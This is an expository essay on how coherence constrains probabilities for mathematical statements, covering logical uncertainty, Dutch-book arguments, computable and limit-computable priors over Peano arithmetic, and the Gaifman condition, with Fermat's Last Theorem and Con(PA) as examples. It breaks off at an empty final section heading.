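# Prior beliefs and coherence in assigning probabilities to mathematical statements

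## What does coherence demand of probabilities for mathematical statements?

Mathematicians believe some claims more firmly than others, even when nobody has proved or refuted them. A number theorist may think one conjecture is nearly certain and another is as likely to be false as true, and may choose what to work on accordingly. Probability is the obvious way to express such beliefs, but it fits them awkwardly because no random process determines whether a conjecture is true.

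In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe two reasons why an observer who knows a computer's program may be unable to predict its output. A hidden coin toss may have decided the input, in which case looking at the coin would settle the question. Or the observer may have all the facts but still need to calculate the answer, as when the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Uncertainty of this second kind, which calculation or proof could remove, is called *logical uncertainty*.

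Ordinary probability theory has rules for how degrees of belief must fit together, and these rules can apply to every sentence of a mathematical language at once. Probabilities that obey the rules are *coherent*. A reasoner's *prior* is the whole assignment of probabilities they start from, while a *prior belief* is the probability they want to give one particular claim before anyone has proved or refuted it. But a coherent prior often excludes sensible prior beliefs.

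### Sentences and theories

A formal language for arithmetic has symbols for zero, adding one, addition, multiplication, and logical words such as "not", "and" and "for all". A *sentence* is a statement in the language with no free variables. "Some number is greater than 3" is a sentence, but "x is greater than 3" is not, because its truth depends on x. A *theory* is a set of axioms together with all the sentences that can be proved from them, which are called its *theorems*. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has the basic rules of addition and multiplication plus the principle of induction. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) is far stronger, and mathematicians can formalise nearly all of their work in it.

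A theory refutes a sentence when it proves the sentence's negation. A sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes is *undecidable* in that theory. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that PA has undecidable sentences, and that adding axioms to PA cannot eliminate them all if the resulting theory is consistent and a program can list its axioms. One standard example, Con(PA), states that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA. PA cannot prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent, and it does not refute Con(PA) either, because PA proves only truths about the natural numbers.

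How a sentence uses "for all" and "there is" matters a good deal. A *Π1 sentence* has the form "for all n, F(n)", where a program can check F(n) for any given n. Several variables in a row count the same as one, so Fermat's Last Theorem is a Π1 sentence: for all positive whole numbers a, b and c and every exponent n greater than 2, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Every false Π1 sentence has a counterexample, which PA can verify, so PA refutes every false Π1 sentence. A Π1 sentence that is undecidable in PA must therefore be true. Con(PA) is such a sentence.

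A *Π2 sentence* has the form "for all n there is an m such that F(n, m)", for instance "for every n there is a prime m larger than n", which Euclid proved. A counterexample to a Π2 sentence is harder to recognise. Given some n, a program can search for a suitable m, but failing to find one so far does not show that none exists. Euclid's proof gives a bound on the search, so one can rewrite this example as a Π1 sentence. Many Π2 sentences come with no such bound.

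### The coherence conditions

Let P be a probability assignment, a function that gives each sentence a number from 0 to 1, and let T be a theory. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, state coherence as two conditions, in which ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

(1) If T proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.

(2) If T proves ¬(φ ∧ ψ), then P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

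The other familiar rules follow quickly. T proves that φ and ¬φ are incompatible, and it also proves φ ∨ ¬φ, so P(φ) + P(¬φ) = 1. If T proves that φ implies ψ, then φ is incompatible with ¬ψ, so P(φ) + P(¬ψ) = P(φ ∨ ¬ψ) ≤ 1. Hence P(φ) ≤ P(ψ), which means a claim is never more probable than its consequences. Sentences that T proves equivalent must therefore have equal probabilities.

T can be extended to a theory that leaves nothing undecided by going through all the sentences of the language and adding each one or its negation, without ever creating a contradiction. The result is called a *complete consistent extension* of T, and there are infinitely many because T leaves so much undecided. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) credits Haim Gaifman with the 1964 theorem that a coherent P is the same thing as a probability distribution over these extensions.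 P(φ) is the probability that an extension drawn at random from this distribution contains φ.

One direction is easy. Every extension contains every theorem of T, so theorems get probability 1, and no extension contains two incompatible sentences, so their probabilities add. The other direction requires showing that the probabilities P assigns to single sentences fit together into one distribution over infinitely many complete theories. Mercier and colleagues do this with the compactness theorem of logic, by which any infinite list of sentences inconsistent with T has a finite part that is already inconsistent with T. This rules out the case in which longer and longer conjunctions keep a sizeable probability although no extension contains them all.

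A coherent reasoner can be uncertain only about statements that belong to some complete extensions of PA and not to others. Con(PA) is one such statement, so a coherent assignment over PA may give it probability 0.7 by putting 0.7 of the weight on the extensions that contain it. A theorem belongs to every extension, so it must get probability 1. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) describes the remaining uncertainty as being about which of the structures satisfying PA's axioms is the "true" natural numbers. Someone wondering about a digit of π has a different kind of uncertainty, because PA's axioms already determine the digit.

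### Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990

Suppose that in 1990 a number theorist gives Fermat's Last Theorem a probability of 0.9. This seems reasonable given the evidence at the time. Wheeler (2023), in *Andrew Wiles' Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, As Expected, Does Not Require*, recounts that Harry Vandiver had settled the prime exponents up to about 2,500 by 1954, with the help of an early computer, and that in 1986 Kenneth Ribet derived the theorem from a conjecture about elliptic curves that many people took seriously. But there was still no proof, and most of the famous attempts had failed.

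Coherence over ZFC nevertheless required assigning probability 1 to Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. A proof in a formal theory is a finite string of symbols that follows fixed rules, and whether such a string exists does not depend on the date or on anyone having written it down. ZFC proves the theorem now, so it also proved it in 1990. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, and about two months into the checking a referee's question exposed a serious gap in it. Wiles repaired the gap with help from Richard Taylor and published a correct proof in May 1995. A sensible observer's confidence would have jumped, dropped and recovered over those two years, while the coherent probability remained 1.

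Even if some rules of coherence are loosened, the 0.9 is hard to defend as long as a claim can never be more probable than its consequences. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues show this with an argument they trace to I. J. Good in 1950. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2 implies φ" is also true, in the logician's sense of "implies". Fermat's Last Theorem is true, so it is a consequence of 1 + 1 = 2, and a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the theorem as of 1 + 1 = 2.

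The choice of theory also matters, as the Fermat case shows. Wiles's proof relies, through its references, on Alexander Grothendieck's "universes", sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Read literally, the proof showed only that the theorem follows from ZFC plus an extra axiom. *The large structures of Grothendieck founded on finite order arithmetic* (McLarty, 2011) removed the doubt about whether the extra axiom was needed by rebuilding Grothendieck's tools in a system much weaker than ZFC.

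Whether PA can prove the theorem is a separate question. McLarty (2010), in *What Does It Take to Prove Fermat's Last Theorem?*, described the answer as "not entirely known". *Fermat's Last Theorem and Catalan's Conjecture in Weak Exponential Arithmetics* (2016) reports that Harvey Friedman has conjectured that a theory weaker than PA suffices. If PA does prove the theorem, coherence over PA also required a probability of 1. If it does not, the theorem is undecidable in PA, since a true theorem has no counterexample that PA could use to disprove it, and 0.9 was permissible. So the number theorist could not have determined whether 0.9 was coherent over PA without solving a hard problem in logic.

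### Four kinds of prior belief

The 0.9 is the simplest kind of prior belief, a probability for one claim. Mathematicians also have other kinds of beliefs, and coherence applies to them differently.

Some beliefs concern how two claims are related. Before Ribet's proof, Gerhard Frey had conjectured that any counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would produce an elliptic curve that is not "modular", contrary to the Shimura–Taniyama–Weil (modularity) conjecture that all such curves are. One could believe this without a firm view on either Fermat or the modularity conjecture. Once Ribet had proved the link, anyone who gave the modularity conjecture a probability of 0.95 had to give Fermat at least 0.95, and our number theorist's 0.9 would have been too low. John Morgan described a similar case, in a passage David Corfield quotes in a comment on Yuan's article. Experts were divided on the Poincaré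 conjecture until William Thurston placed it inside a broader conjecture and gathered evidence for the broader one. That evidence did not bear directly on Poincaré, but a consensus formed that both conjectures were true.

Coherence over a theory that proves both claims removes such links, because each claim gets probability 1 and learning one cannot change the probability of the other. Mathematicians can also sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false (some elliptic curves would not be modular), but a coherent assignment over ZFC gives that supposition probability 0, which leaves probabilities conditional on it undefined.

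A third kind of belief is about frequency within a family of claims. Yuan gives two examples: the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, where most people would give each possible digit probability 1/10, and whether some very large number N is prime. Before anyone tries dividing N, a fair guess for the probability that it is prime is 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for N near 10¹⁰⁰. These beliefs conflict with coherence more completely than the others do, because a long enough calculation decides every claim about a given digit. A coherent assignment over PA therefore gives each of these claims 0 or 1, so 1/10 is wrong in every case.

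Finally, a reasoner may trust a set of axioms. PA has infinitely many, since induction contributes one for each property the language can express, and trusting each axiom does not guarantee trusting them all together. If a reasoner gave each axiom 0.99 and treated the doubts as independent, the first 500 would have a joint probability below 1%. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues therefore express trust as a condition on longer and longer conjunctions of the axioms: their probability should approach a limit above 0. This only makes sense for a prior that is coherent over something weaker than PA, such as pure logic, because coherence over PA gives every axiom probability 1. Trust can also extend beyond the starting theory. Someone who accepts PA and later accepts Con(PA) can drop the extensions of PA that contain the negation of Con(PA) and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Of the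 four kinds of belief, trust in axioms is the easiest to reconcile with coherence, because it can concern statements that the theory leaves open.

### The betting argument

The classic argument for the two conditions comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It treats P(φ) as the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to the reasoner, that together guarantee the reasoner a loss.

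Suppose a ticket on a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Let φ and ψ be incompatible, and suppose the reasoner prices their tickets at $0.50 and $0.40 but prices the ticket on φ ∨ ψ at only $0.80. A bookie sells the reasoner the two separate tickets for $0.90 and buys the ticket on φ ∨ ψ for $0.80. The payouts cancel whether φ, ψ or neither is true, so the bookie keeps $0.10. If the reasoner had priced φ ∨ ψ too high instead, the bookie would reverse the trades. If the reasoner prices a theorem below $1, the bookie profits by buying that ticket and collecting the $1.

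That last trade is the weak point, because the bookie can be sure of the profit only by knowing that the sentence is a theorem. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues cite Ellery Eells, who observed in 1990 that a bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. So only a reasoner with *logical omniscience*, who knows every consequence of the axioms, is safe. Our number theorist would have sold a ticket on Fermat for $0.90 in 1990 and paid out $1 five years later. But no bookie in 1990 had the proof, and anyone who bought the ticket thought they were gambling. The loss shows that the number theorist didn't know something, which is a much less serious fault than irrationality. Eells and, earlier, Ian Hacking concluded that the betting standard needed to be weaker for reasoners with limited time.

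Even a reasoner with unlimited time would face a further problem. Bets on mathematics pay out when somebody produces a proof, so a bet on a sentence that is undecidable in the chosen theory never pays. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if its sentence is proved in PA, and there are tickets on Con(PA), on its negation, and on the disjunction of the two. PA proves the disjunction, so that ticket pays, but the separate tickets never do. A bookie can still profit if the separate prices add up to more than the price of the disjunction. But if they add up to less, the bookie would have to buy the separate tickets and sell the disjunction, and would then owe a dollar and collect nothing. With bets of this sort, the argument supports only P(φ) + P(ψ) ≤ P(φ ∨ ψ), which is half of condition (2).

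Coherence can still serve as an ideal. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues treat it as the state a reasoner could reach after thinking forever, having proved everything provable and given consistent probabilities to the rest. That seems right, but it doesn't help the number theorist of 1990 choose between 0.9 and 0.2, since either number could later be revised to 1.

### Non-dogmatic and computable priors

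Beyond being coherent, a prior can be *non-dogmatic*, meaning that it gives probability 0 only to sentences that are ruled out. If "ruled out" means refuted by the theory, then P(φ) > 0 for every φ the theory does not refute. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, explain why this property matters for learning. The probability of φ after learning ψ is P(φ ∧ ψ) / P(ψ). If P(φ) = 0, the numerator is 0 for every ψ, so no evidence can raise the probability of φ. Likewise, no evidence can lower a probability of 1. Over PA, someone who gives Con(PA) probability 1 counts as dogmatic, because PA does not refute ¬Con(PA), although most mathematicians would find this certainty harmless. Hutter and colleagues also use a weaker condition, in which a sentence is ruled out when no model of a certain restricted kind makes it true.

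The other property is whether the probabilities can be computed. An assignment is *computable* if some program can take any sentence and any desired precision and return the sentence's probability to that precision after finitely many steps. It is *computable in the limit* if some program can take any sentence and produce a series of guesses that settle on the right probability, even if it never indicates when they have settled.

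Whether a given number is prime is computable, since a program can try all the smaller divisors and stop, but whether PA proves a given sentence is computable only in the limit. A program can start with the answer "no", search all possible proofs in order, and switch to "yes" if it finds one. Its answer changes at most once and is eventually correct, but while it displays "no", an observer can't tell whether it will later find a proof. Coherence over PA requires probability 1 for exactly the sentences this search would find proofs for. Mercier and colleagues prove that no coherent assignment over PA is computable, though some are computable in the limit.

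## How much freedom does coherence leave for prior beliefs?

Coherence over ZFC requires every theorem of ZFC to have probability 1, so a number theorist in 1990 could not coherently give Fermat's Last Theorem a probability of 0.9. One remedy is to require probabilities to respect only some of the logical relations between sentences. Some authors instead strengthen coherence by tying the probability of each general claim to the probabilities of its instances. The weakest version of coherence permits almost any prior belief, while the strongest, applied to arithmetic, permits only probability 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones.

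### Respecting only "and", "or" and "not"

*Propositional coherence* applies the two coherence conditions only to logical facts that a truth table can establish. A truth table shows that "A or not A" holds whatever A is, but it treats a "for all" statement like Fermat's Last Theorem, or a bare equation like 7 + 5 = 12, as a single unit. A propositionally coherent reasoner can give these units any probabilities and correlate them in any way.

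This allows the 0.9, as well as beliefs about how claims are related. Suppose that after Ribet's proof the number theorist gives 0.85 to "Fermat and the modularity conjecture are both true", 0.05 to "Fermat is true and modularity is false" and 0.1 to "both are false". The combination that Ribet excluded, in which modularity is true and Fermat is false, gets 0. Fermat then has probability 0.9, and probability 1 conditional on modularity. Since the probability that Fermat is false is 0.1, the number theorist can also reason about what would follow if it were. Good's argument does not make Fermat certain here, because if 1 + 1 = 2 has probability 1, then "1 + 1 = 2 implies Fermat" has the same probability as Fermat, 0.9.

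Coherence allows foolish beliefs as well as sensible ones. A reasoner could give Fermat's Last Theorem probability 0.9 and its special case for cubes 0.2, because no truth table connects the claim for all exponents with the claim for exponent 3. Similarly, if a reasoner gives each of the ten possible values of a distant digit of π probability 1/10 and treats the ten claims as independent, these probabilities imply a 35% chance that the digit has no value and a 26% chance that it has more than one. The reasoner can fix this by putting probability 1/10 on each of the ten combinations in which exactly one claim is true. But the reasoner has to notice this relation and build it in, and do the same for every other relation that seems important.

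Any sentence contains finitely many units, say k, so its truth table has 2ᵏ rows. If the reasoner has a computable rule for the probability of each row, a program can compute the sentence's probability by adding the probabilities of the rows in which the sentence is true. This computation always finishes, though it may be slow. The simplest such rule treats all units as independent.

### Respecting everything that PA proves

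Coherence over PA is much stricter. It fixes the probability of every sentence that PA proves or refutes, as with the digits of π, and leaves a choice only on undecidable sentences. Any one of those can have any probability from 0 to 1, as Con(PA) had 0.7.

With several undecidable sentences, the reasoner can divide the probability in any way among the combinations of truth values that are consistent with PA. Let PA′ be PA plus the axiom Con(PA). If PA′ is free of contradictions, then so is PA, so Con(PA′) implies Con(PA). This rules out one of the four combinations, in which Con(PA′) is true and Con(PA) is false. A cautious logician might give 0.7 to "both are true", 0.2 to "Con(PA) is true and Con(PA′) is false", and 0.1 to "both are false". Any other three probabilities that add up to 1 would also be coherent.

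Mathematicians rarely want the freedom to choose probabilities for undecidable sentences, and they cannot easily tell which sentences are undecidable. No program can list the undecidable sentences of PA. If one could, running it alongside a search for proofs and refutations would eventually put every sentence on one of three lists, which would decide which sentences are theorems. The argument that follows shows that no program can do that.

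### Why no program can compute the probabilities

Suppose that P is coherent over PA and that a program computes it. We can then build a program S that takes any sentence φ, computes P(φ) to within 1/4, and prints "yes" if the approximation is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. S prints "yes" if φ is a theorem of PA, because then P(φ) = 1, and "no" if PA refutes φ, because then P(φ) = 0. If φ is undecidable, either output will do. So S always stops, and it separates the theorems from the refutable sentences.

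No such program exists. By Gödel's method of self-reference, there is a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "S prints 'no' when given D". If S prints "yes" on D, then D is false, and PA can prove this by tracing the run of S step by step. PA therefore refutes D, and S should have printed "no". If S prints "no", PA can prove that too, so PA proves D and S should have printed "yes". Either way, S fails to separate the two sets, so P is not computable.

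Given any computable prior that is supposed to be coherent over PA, the proof mechanically produces a sentence on which it fails. *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics* (Cheng, 2022) gives the general notion behind this. Two disjoint sets of sentences are *effectively inseparable* if a single procedure, given programs that list any two larger disjoint sets, one containing each of the originals, returns a sentence on neither list. The theorems and refutable sentences of PA are a standard example.

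The same fact reveals a drawback of propositional coherence. The essay *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* points out that a computable prior gives the logically consistent outcomes a total probability of zero. Suppose that a computable, propositionally coherent prior put some positive weight w on the ways of assigning truth values that agree with everything PA proves. As n grows, the probability that the first n theorems are all true falls towards w, so for some large enough n, w is more than two thirds of that probability. After conditioning on those n theorems, every theorem has probability above 2/3 and every refutable sentence has probability below 1/3, and a program can still compute these values. The program could then separate theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible, so w must be 0. Each theorem may still have a high probability on its own, but the probability that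 the first n are all true falls towards 0 as n grows.

The question of how much it matters that no program can compute a prior goes back to Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a system for calculating how far evidence confirms a hypothesis. Hilary Putnam's *A Definition of Degree of Confirmation for Very Rich Languages* (1956) took up the complaint that Carnap's definitions covered only very simple languages, too simple for empirical science. Putnam later compared an inductive logic to the design of a learning machine. Mercier and colleagues draw two demands from this work: the language must be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and the probabilities must be accessible to a reasoner. They take the first to require at least arithmetic and treat computability as the gold standard for the second, but a prior that is coherent over PA cannot satisfy both.

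In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild argues that a rule no computable reasoner can follow is not a rule for real reasoners, because "ought" implies "can". Coherence over PA is such a rule, since no computable reasoner can satisfy it even with unlimited time and memory. Lopez-Wild concludes only that reasoners have no obligation to satisfy the rule, not that they are obliged to violate it. On this view, the number theorist who assigned 0.9 violated no obligation to be coherent.

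### A prior that settles in the limit

A program can achieve coherence over PA if it only has to settle on the right probabilities eventually. Mercier and colleagues build a coherent prior of this kind from Solomon Feferman's 1960 observation that PA can define complete extensions of itself.

We can list all the sentences of the language in some order and start with the theorems of PA. For each sentence on the list, we add it if the theory built so far does not refute it, and otherwise add its negation. The theory stays consistent at every step, and in the end it contains each sentence or its negation. Giving probability 1 to the sentences it contains and 0 to the others produces a coherent assignment.

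The only obstacle to computing this is that a program cannot always tell whether the theory so far refutes the next sentence. But it can start by assuming that it doesn't and switch if it finds a refutation, so its decision about the first sentence changes at most once. After that decision has settled, the decision about the second sentence can change at most once more, and so on down the list. The program may revise its first n decisions up to 2ⁿ − 1 times in total, but every decision eventually settles.

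The order of the list affects which undecidable sentences the construction adds. If Con(PA) comes first, the construction adds it. If ¬Con(PA) comes first, the construction adds that instead, because PA does not refute it. The resulting theory is consistent but includes the false statement that PA proves a contradiction. A reasoner can therefore accept or reject any one undecidable sentence by putting it or its negation first.

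An assignment that uses only 0 and 1 is a poor prior, since conditioning can never change it. Mercier and colleagues therefore mix several completions. They start each construction from a different set of additional assumptions and give the resulting assignments P₀, …, Pₘ positive weights q₀, …, qₘ that add up to 1:

P(φ) = q₀P₀(φ) + q₁P₁(φ) + … + qₘPₘ(φ)

The mixture is coherent, and it is computable in the limit because each of its parts is. The extra assumptions in the paper concern non-mathematical predicates, but undecidable sentences of arithmetic work equally well. The cautious logician can build three completions and give weight 0.7 to one that contains Con(PA) and Con(PA′), 0.2 to one that contains Con(PA) and ¬Con(PA′), and 0.1 to one that contains ¬Con(PA). If the logician later accepts Con(PA), the third completion is ruled out and the probability of Con(PA′) rises from 0.7 to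 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

A finite mixture is still dogmatic about most things. Given ten completions, take eleven sentences that exclude one another and that PA does not refute. Each completion contains at most one of them, so at least one sentence is in none and has probability 0. An infinite mixture avoids this. For the i-th sentence on the list, build a completion with that sentence moved to the front, and give it weight 2⁻ⁱ. Every sentence that PA does not refute then has positive probability, and a program can still approximate the whole sum in the limit. (The Demski prior is a random relative of this construction, in which sentences come up by chance instead of in a fixed order.)

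A coherent prior can be non-dogmatic, include chosen beliefs about undecidable sentences, and be computable in the limit. Mercier and colleagues show that their approach cannot improve much on computability in the limit. Their argument converts any coherent P into a completion of PA. We go through the sentences in order, each time choosing the sentence or its negation so that all the choices so far have positive probability together. At least one option always works, and a program that computes P will eventually find one by approximating the probabilities closely enough to confirm that one is positive. The choices never conflict with PA, since a conflict would involve finitely many of them and give their conjunction probability 0. A computable P would therefore give a computable completion of PA, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

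Besides computable priors, the paper rules out priors for which a program can only supply lower bounds, such as "the probability is 0.6 or more", and improve them forever, as well as the version with upper bounds. Because P(φ) = 1 − P(¬φ), a lower bound for ¬φ gives an upper bound for φ, so a program whose lower bounds approach the true probability of every sentence could compute each probability to any accuracy. The priors that are computable in the limit vary somewhat in how much information they take to compute, because certain completions of PA take less than a full list of which programs halt. But none of these priors can have a computable error bound, since the bound would make the prior computable.

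Mercier and colleagues judge the prior to be as useless in practice as one that arithmetic cannot define, because the program's current guess may be 0.9 when the final value is 0, with nothing to warn the reasoner. Statisticians also rely on methods that are exactly right only in the limit, but they usually know how fast the errors shrink. The criticism is fair to this program, whose guesses have no merit before they settle, but it leaves open whether another program could make useful guesses along the way. Mercier and colleagues suggest no longer requiring a reasoner to know all theorems. They would require only that someone who has learned A, and learned that A implies B, is certain of B, which propositional coherence already guarantees.

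### Adding the Gaifman condition

Coherence over PA allows a strange combination of beliefs. A reasoner may be certain of F(0), F(1), F(2) and every later instance, and still give "for all n, F(n)" a probability of 0.5. The *Gaifman condition* forbids this:

P(for all n, F(n)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(0) ∧ F(1) ∧ … ∧ F(n))

The corresponding rule for "there is an n such that F(n)" uses "or" in place of "and". The condition is natural if 0, 1, 2 and so on are the only numbers, and it appeals to anyone who wants a prior that allows learning general laws from their instances. Over arithmetic, however, it leaves no freedom for prior beliefs. Mercier and colleagues prove that any assignment that is coherent over PA and satisfies the Gaifman condition gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one 0.

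The proof works up from simple sentences to complicated ones. It starts with sentences whose quantifiers all have a stated limit, such as "some number between 2 and 90 divides 91". A program can check these by trying all the cases. PA proves the true ones and refutes the false ones, so their probabilities already match the truth.

Now suppose that the probabilities match the truth for all sentences with up to k alternating blocks of unbounded quantifiers, and consider the sentence "for all n, F(n)", where each instance F(n) has k blocks.

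- If the sentence is true, every instance is true and has probability 1. Every finite conjunction of instances then has probability 1 too, and so does the limit.
- If the sentence is false, some instance F(j) is false and has probability 0. Every conjunction that includes F(j) has probability 0, and so does the limit.

The sentence "there is an n such that F(n)" is the negation of "for all n, not F(n)", so its probability is 1 minus the probability of that second sentence. Since the second probability matches the truth, the first does too. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one with its quantifiers in front, so repeating this step extends the proof to all of them.

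Two details in the published version need correcting. The theorem statement has the product P(φ) · P(ψ) instead of the sum P(φ) + P(ψ), which additivity requires and the proof uses. The proof also starts with sentences of the form "there is an n such that F(n)", where a program can check each F(n). It relies on PA proving all the true ones, but PA does not refute all the false ones. For example, ¬Con(PA) has this form and is false, but PA does not decide it. Starting one level lower, with the checkable sentences, as above, fixes the second error.

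Con(PA) is an example of this collapse. For each number n, PA proves that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. Each of these facts has probability 1, and so does every conjunction of them. The Gaifman condition then requires Con(PA) to have probability 1 as well, so the logician can no longer assign 0.1 to ¬Con(PA). That 0.1 had gone to extensions of PA in which some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, but none of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, ... does. These extensions are consistent because they describe structures with additional, "nonstandard" numbers that come after all the ordinary ones. The Gaifman condition gives them probability 0, and the set of all true sentences is the only complete extension left with positive probability.

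Only one assignment satisfies the Gaifman condition, and it cannot be computed, even in the limit. It gives probability 1 to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines this set, whereas a formula can define any assignment that is computable in the limit. The assignment is also dogmatic relative to PA, because it gives probability 0 to ¬Con(PA), which PA cannot disprove. Hutter and colleagues found the same conflict in a more general logic, where the condition is incompatible with giving positive probability to every sentence that has a model, but compatible with their weaker requirement.

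The table shows which probabilities each version permits for three claims.

| | "And", "or" and "not" only | Everything PA proves | PA and the Gaifman condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 7 | Any, including 1/10 | 1 if the digit is 7, otherwise 0 | 1 if the digit is 7, otherwise 0 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Any, including 0.9 | 1 if PA proves it, otherwise any | 1 |
| Con(PA) | Any | Any | 1 |
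| Can a program compute such an assignment? | Yes, for suitable choices | Only in the limit, for suitable choices | No, not even in the limit |

### Keeping uncertainty for non-mathematical claims

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, add "empirical" predicates to the language of arithmetic, such as H(n) for "the nth toss of this coin lands heads". Their probabilities range over possible worlds that all have the same numbers, addition and multiplication, and differ only in which tosses land heads. Every true sentence of pure arithmetic therefore has probability 1, but the reasoner can hold any coherent opinion about the coin.

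That opinion need only cover what Gaifman and Snir call *elementary sentences*, which combine claims about particular tosses using "and", "or" and "not". If the tosses are independent and each lands heads with probability p, a conjunction that specifies k heads and m tails has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ. The Gaifman condition then determines the probability of every other sentence, including ones that mix coins with number theory. For example, "Infinitely many prime-numbered tosses land heads" has probability 1 whenever p is above 0, because there are infinitely many primes.

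Call two priors compatible if, roughly, neither rules out anything that the other allows. Gaifman and Snir prove that, with probability 1, two reasoners with compatible priors approach agreement as they observe more coin tosses. A fair-coin prior gives "every toss lands heads" probability 0, since (1/2)ⁿ shrinks to 0 as n grows, and no run of heads can change that. A reasoner can instead reserve some probability for this hypothesis and for others like it. But Gaifman and Snir also find that giving positive probability to every consistent hypothesis in wider classes requires priors that are harder to define.

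Tarski's theorem still applies to the complete assignment, which includes all the truths of arithmetic. Gaifman and Snir acknowledge this and measure a prior's complexity by its values on elementary sentences alone. By that measure, the independent-coin prior is computable whenever p is.

Mercier and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of having arithmetic in the language. Elementary sentences contain no mathematics except the names of the numbers, so the definable part of the prior covers only simple claims about particular tosses, and no formula can extend it to the whole language. One could extend it to arithmetical sentences with a limited number of quantifier blocks, but a computable prior would then cover only the sentences with no unbounded quantifiers. They also show that deleting the Gaifman condition would not help. If every world contains just the ordinary numbers,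 "there is an n such that H(n)" is true in exactly the worlds where H(0) or H(1) or some later instance is true, and the condition follows from the other rules. Avoiding it requires replacing "true in every world" with "provable", as coherence over PA does.

How serious the objection is depends on what the prior is for. A statistician who studies coins doesn't need to doubt arithmetic, and the elementary values do determine the probabilities of much richer hypotheses, even when no program can calculate them. But these priors are no use for representing someone's prior beliefs about mathematics. They all give Fermat's Last Theorem probability 1, however likely the person thought it was in 1990, before it was proved.

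## Can a few chosen beliefs be extended to every sentence?

A coherent assignment gives a probability to each of the infinitely many sentences of arithmetic, but a number theorist may have firm views on five conjectures and vaguer ones on a few dozen more. The most direct way to include such prior beliefs is to write down probabilities for those few sentences and look for a coherent assignment that contains them. Hutter and colleagues prove under what conditions one exists, and they give a rule for choosing when there are several.

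### Testing a set of beliefs

Suppose the reasoner has chosen probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for the sentences φ₁, …, φₙ. Each sentence may be true or false, so there are 2ⁿ combinations of truth values. For two sentences A and B, the combinations are "A and B", "A without B", "B without A" and "neither". A combination is impossible if the theory refutes it.

The extension theorem says that a coherent assignment with the chosen probabilities exists exactly when we can give each combination S a number a(S) such that:

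- no a(S) is negative;
- the a(S) add up to 1;
- a(S) = 0 if S is impossible;
- for each i, the a(S) of the combinations in which φᵢ is true add up to pᵢ.

One half of the proof is immediate. If a coherent P has the chosen probabilities, then setting a(S) = P(S) meets all four conditions. For the other half, suppose we have found suitable numbers a(S). Take any coherent, non-dogmatic prior ξ, condition it on each possible combination in turn, and average the results:

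P(φ) = the sum, over all possible combinations S, of a(S) · ξ(φ | S)

Each ξ(φ | S) is defined because ξ gives every possible combination a positive probability. P is coherent because it is an average of coherent assignments. Conditioning on S gives φᵢ probability 1 if φᵢ is true in S and 0 otherwise, so P(φᵢ) = pᵢ, as the reasoner wanted. Hutter and colleagues state the theorem for pure logic, with no axioms about numbers, but the same proof works over PA if ξ is non-dogmatic relative to PA.

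Let A be Con(PA′) and B be Con(PA), the two consistency statements from the cautious logician's example. PA proves that A implies B, so "A without B" is impossible. Suppose the logician wants P(A) = 0.6 and P(B) = 0.5. Then "A and B" must get 0.6, because it is the only possible combination in which A is true. The probabilities of "A and B" and "B without A" must add up to 0.5, so there is no solution, because "B without A" would have to get −0.1. With P(A) = 0.6, any P(B) from 0.6 to 1 would have worked.

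A bookie could exploit the clash by selling the logician a ticket on A for $0.60 and buying one on B for $0.50. If both statements are true, or both false, the payouts cancel and the bookie keeps $0.10. If only B is true, the bookie also collects a dollar. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) presents de Finetti's general theorem that a finite list of betting prices avoids a sure loss exactly when some probability function agrees with all of them. So testing beliefs against the four conditions amounts to looking for a Dutch book.

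The equations are older than the theorem. Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, used them for expert systems, which were programs that reasoned from rules supplied by human specialists. One of Nilsson's examples is the probabilistic version of the inference from "P" and "P implies Q" to "Q". The two premises confine the probability of the conclusion to a range:

P(P implies Q) + P(P) − 1 ≤ P(Q) ≤ P(P implies Q)

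A number theorist whose probabilities respect only the logic of "and", "or" and "not" might give the modularity conjecture a probability of 0.6. They might give "modularity implies Fermat" 0.98, because Ribet's proof of it is new and long. Fermat's Last Theorem can then have any probability from 0.58 to 0.98.

When the numbers are inconsistent, Nilsson suggests moving them to nearby consistent values, perhaps changing some more than others. The logician who wanted 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B could settle on 0.55 for both. If the 0.5 for B was the firmer opinion, it would make more sense to lower A to 0.5 and leave B unchanged. The reasoner has to decide which beliefs to change, because the equations show only that the numbers are inconsistent.

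### The price of doubting a theorem

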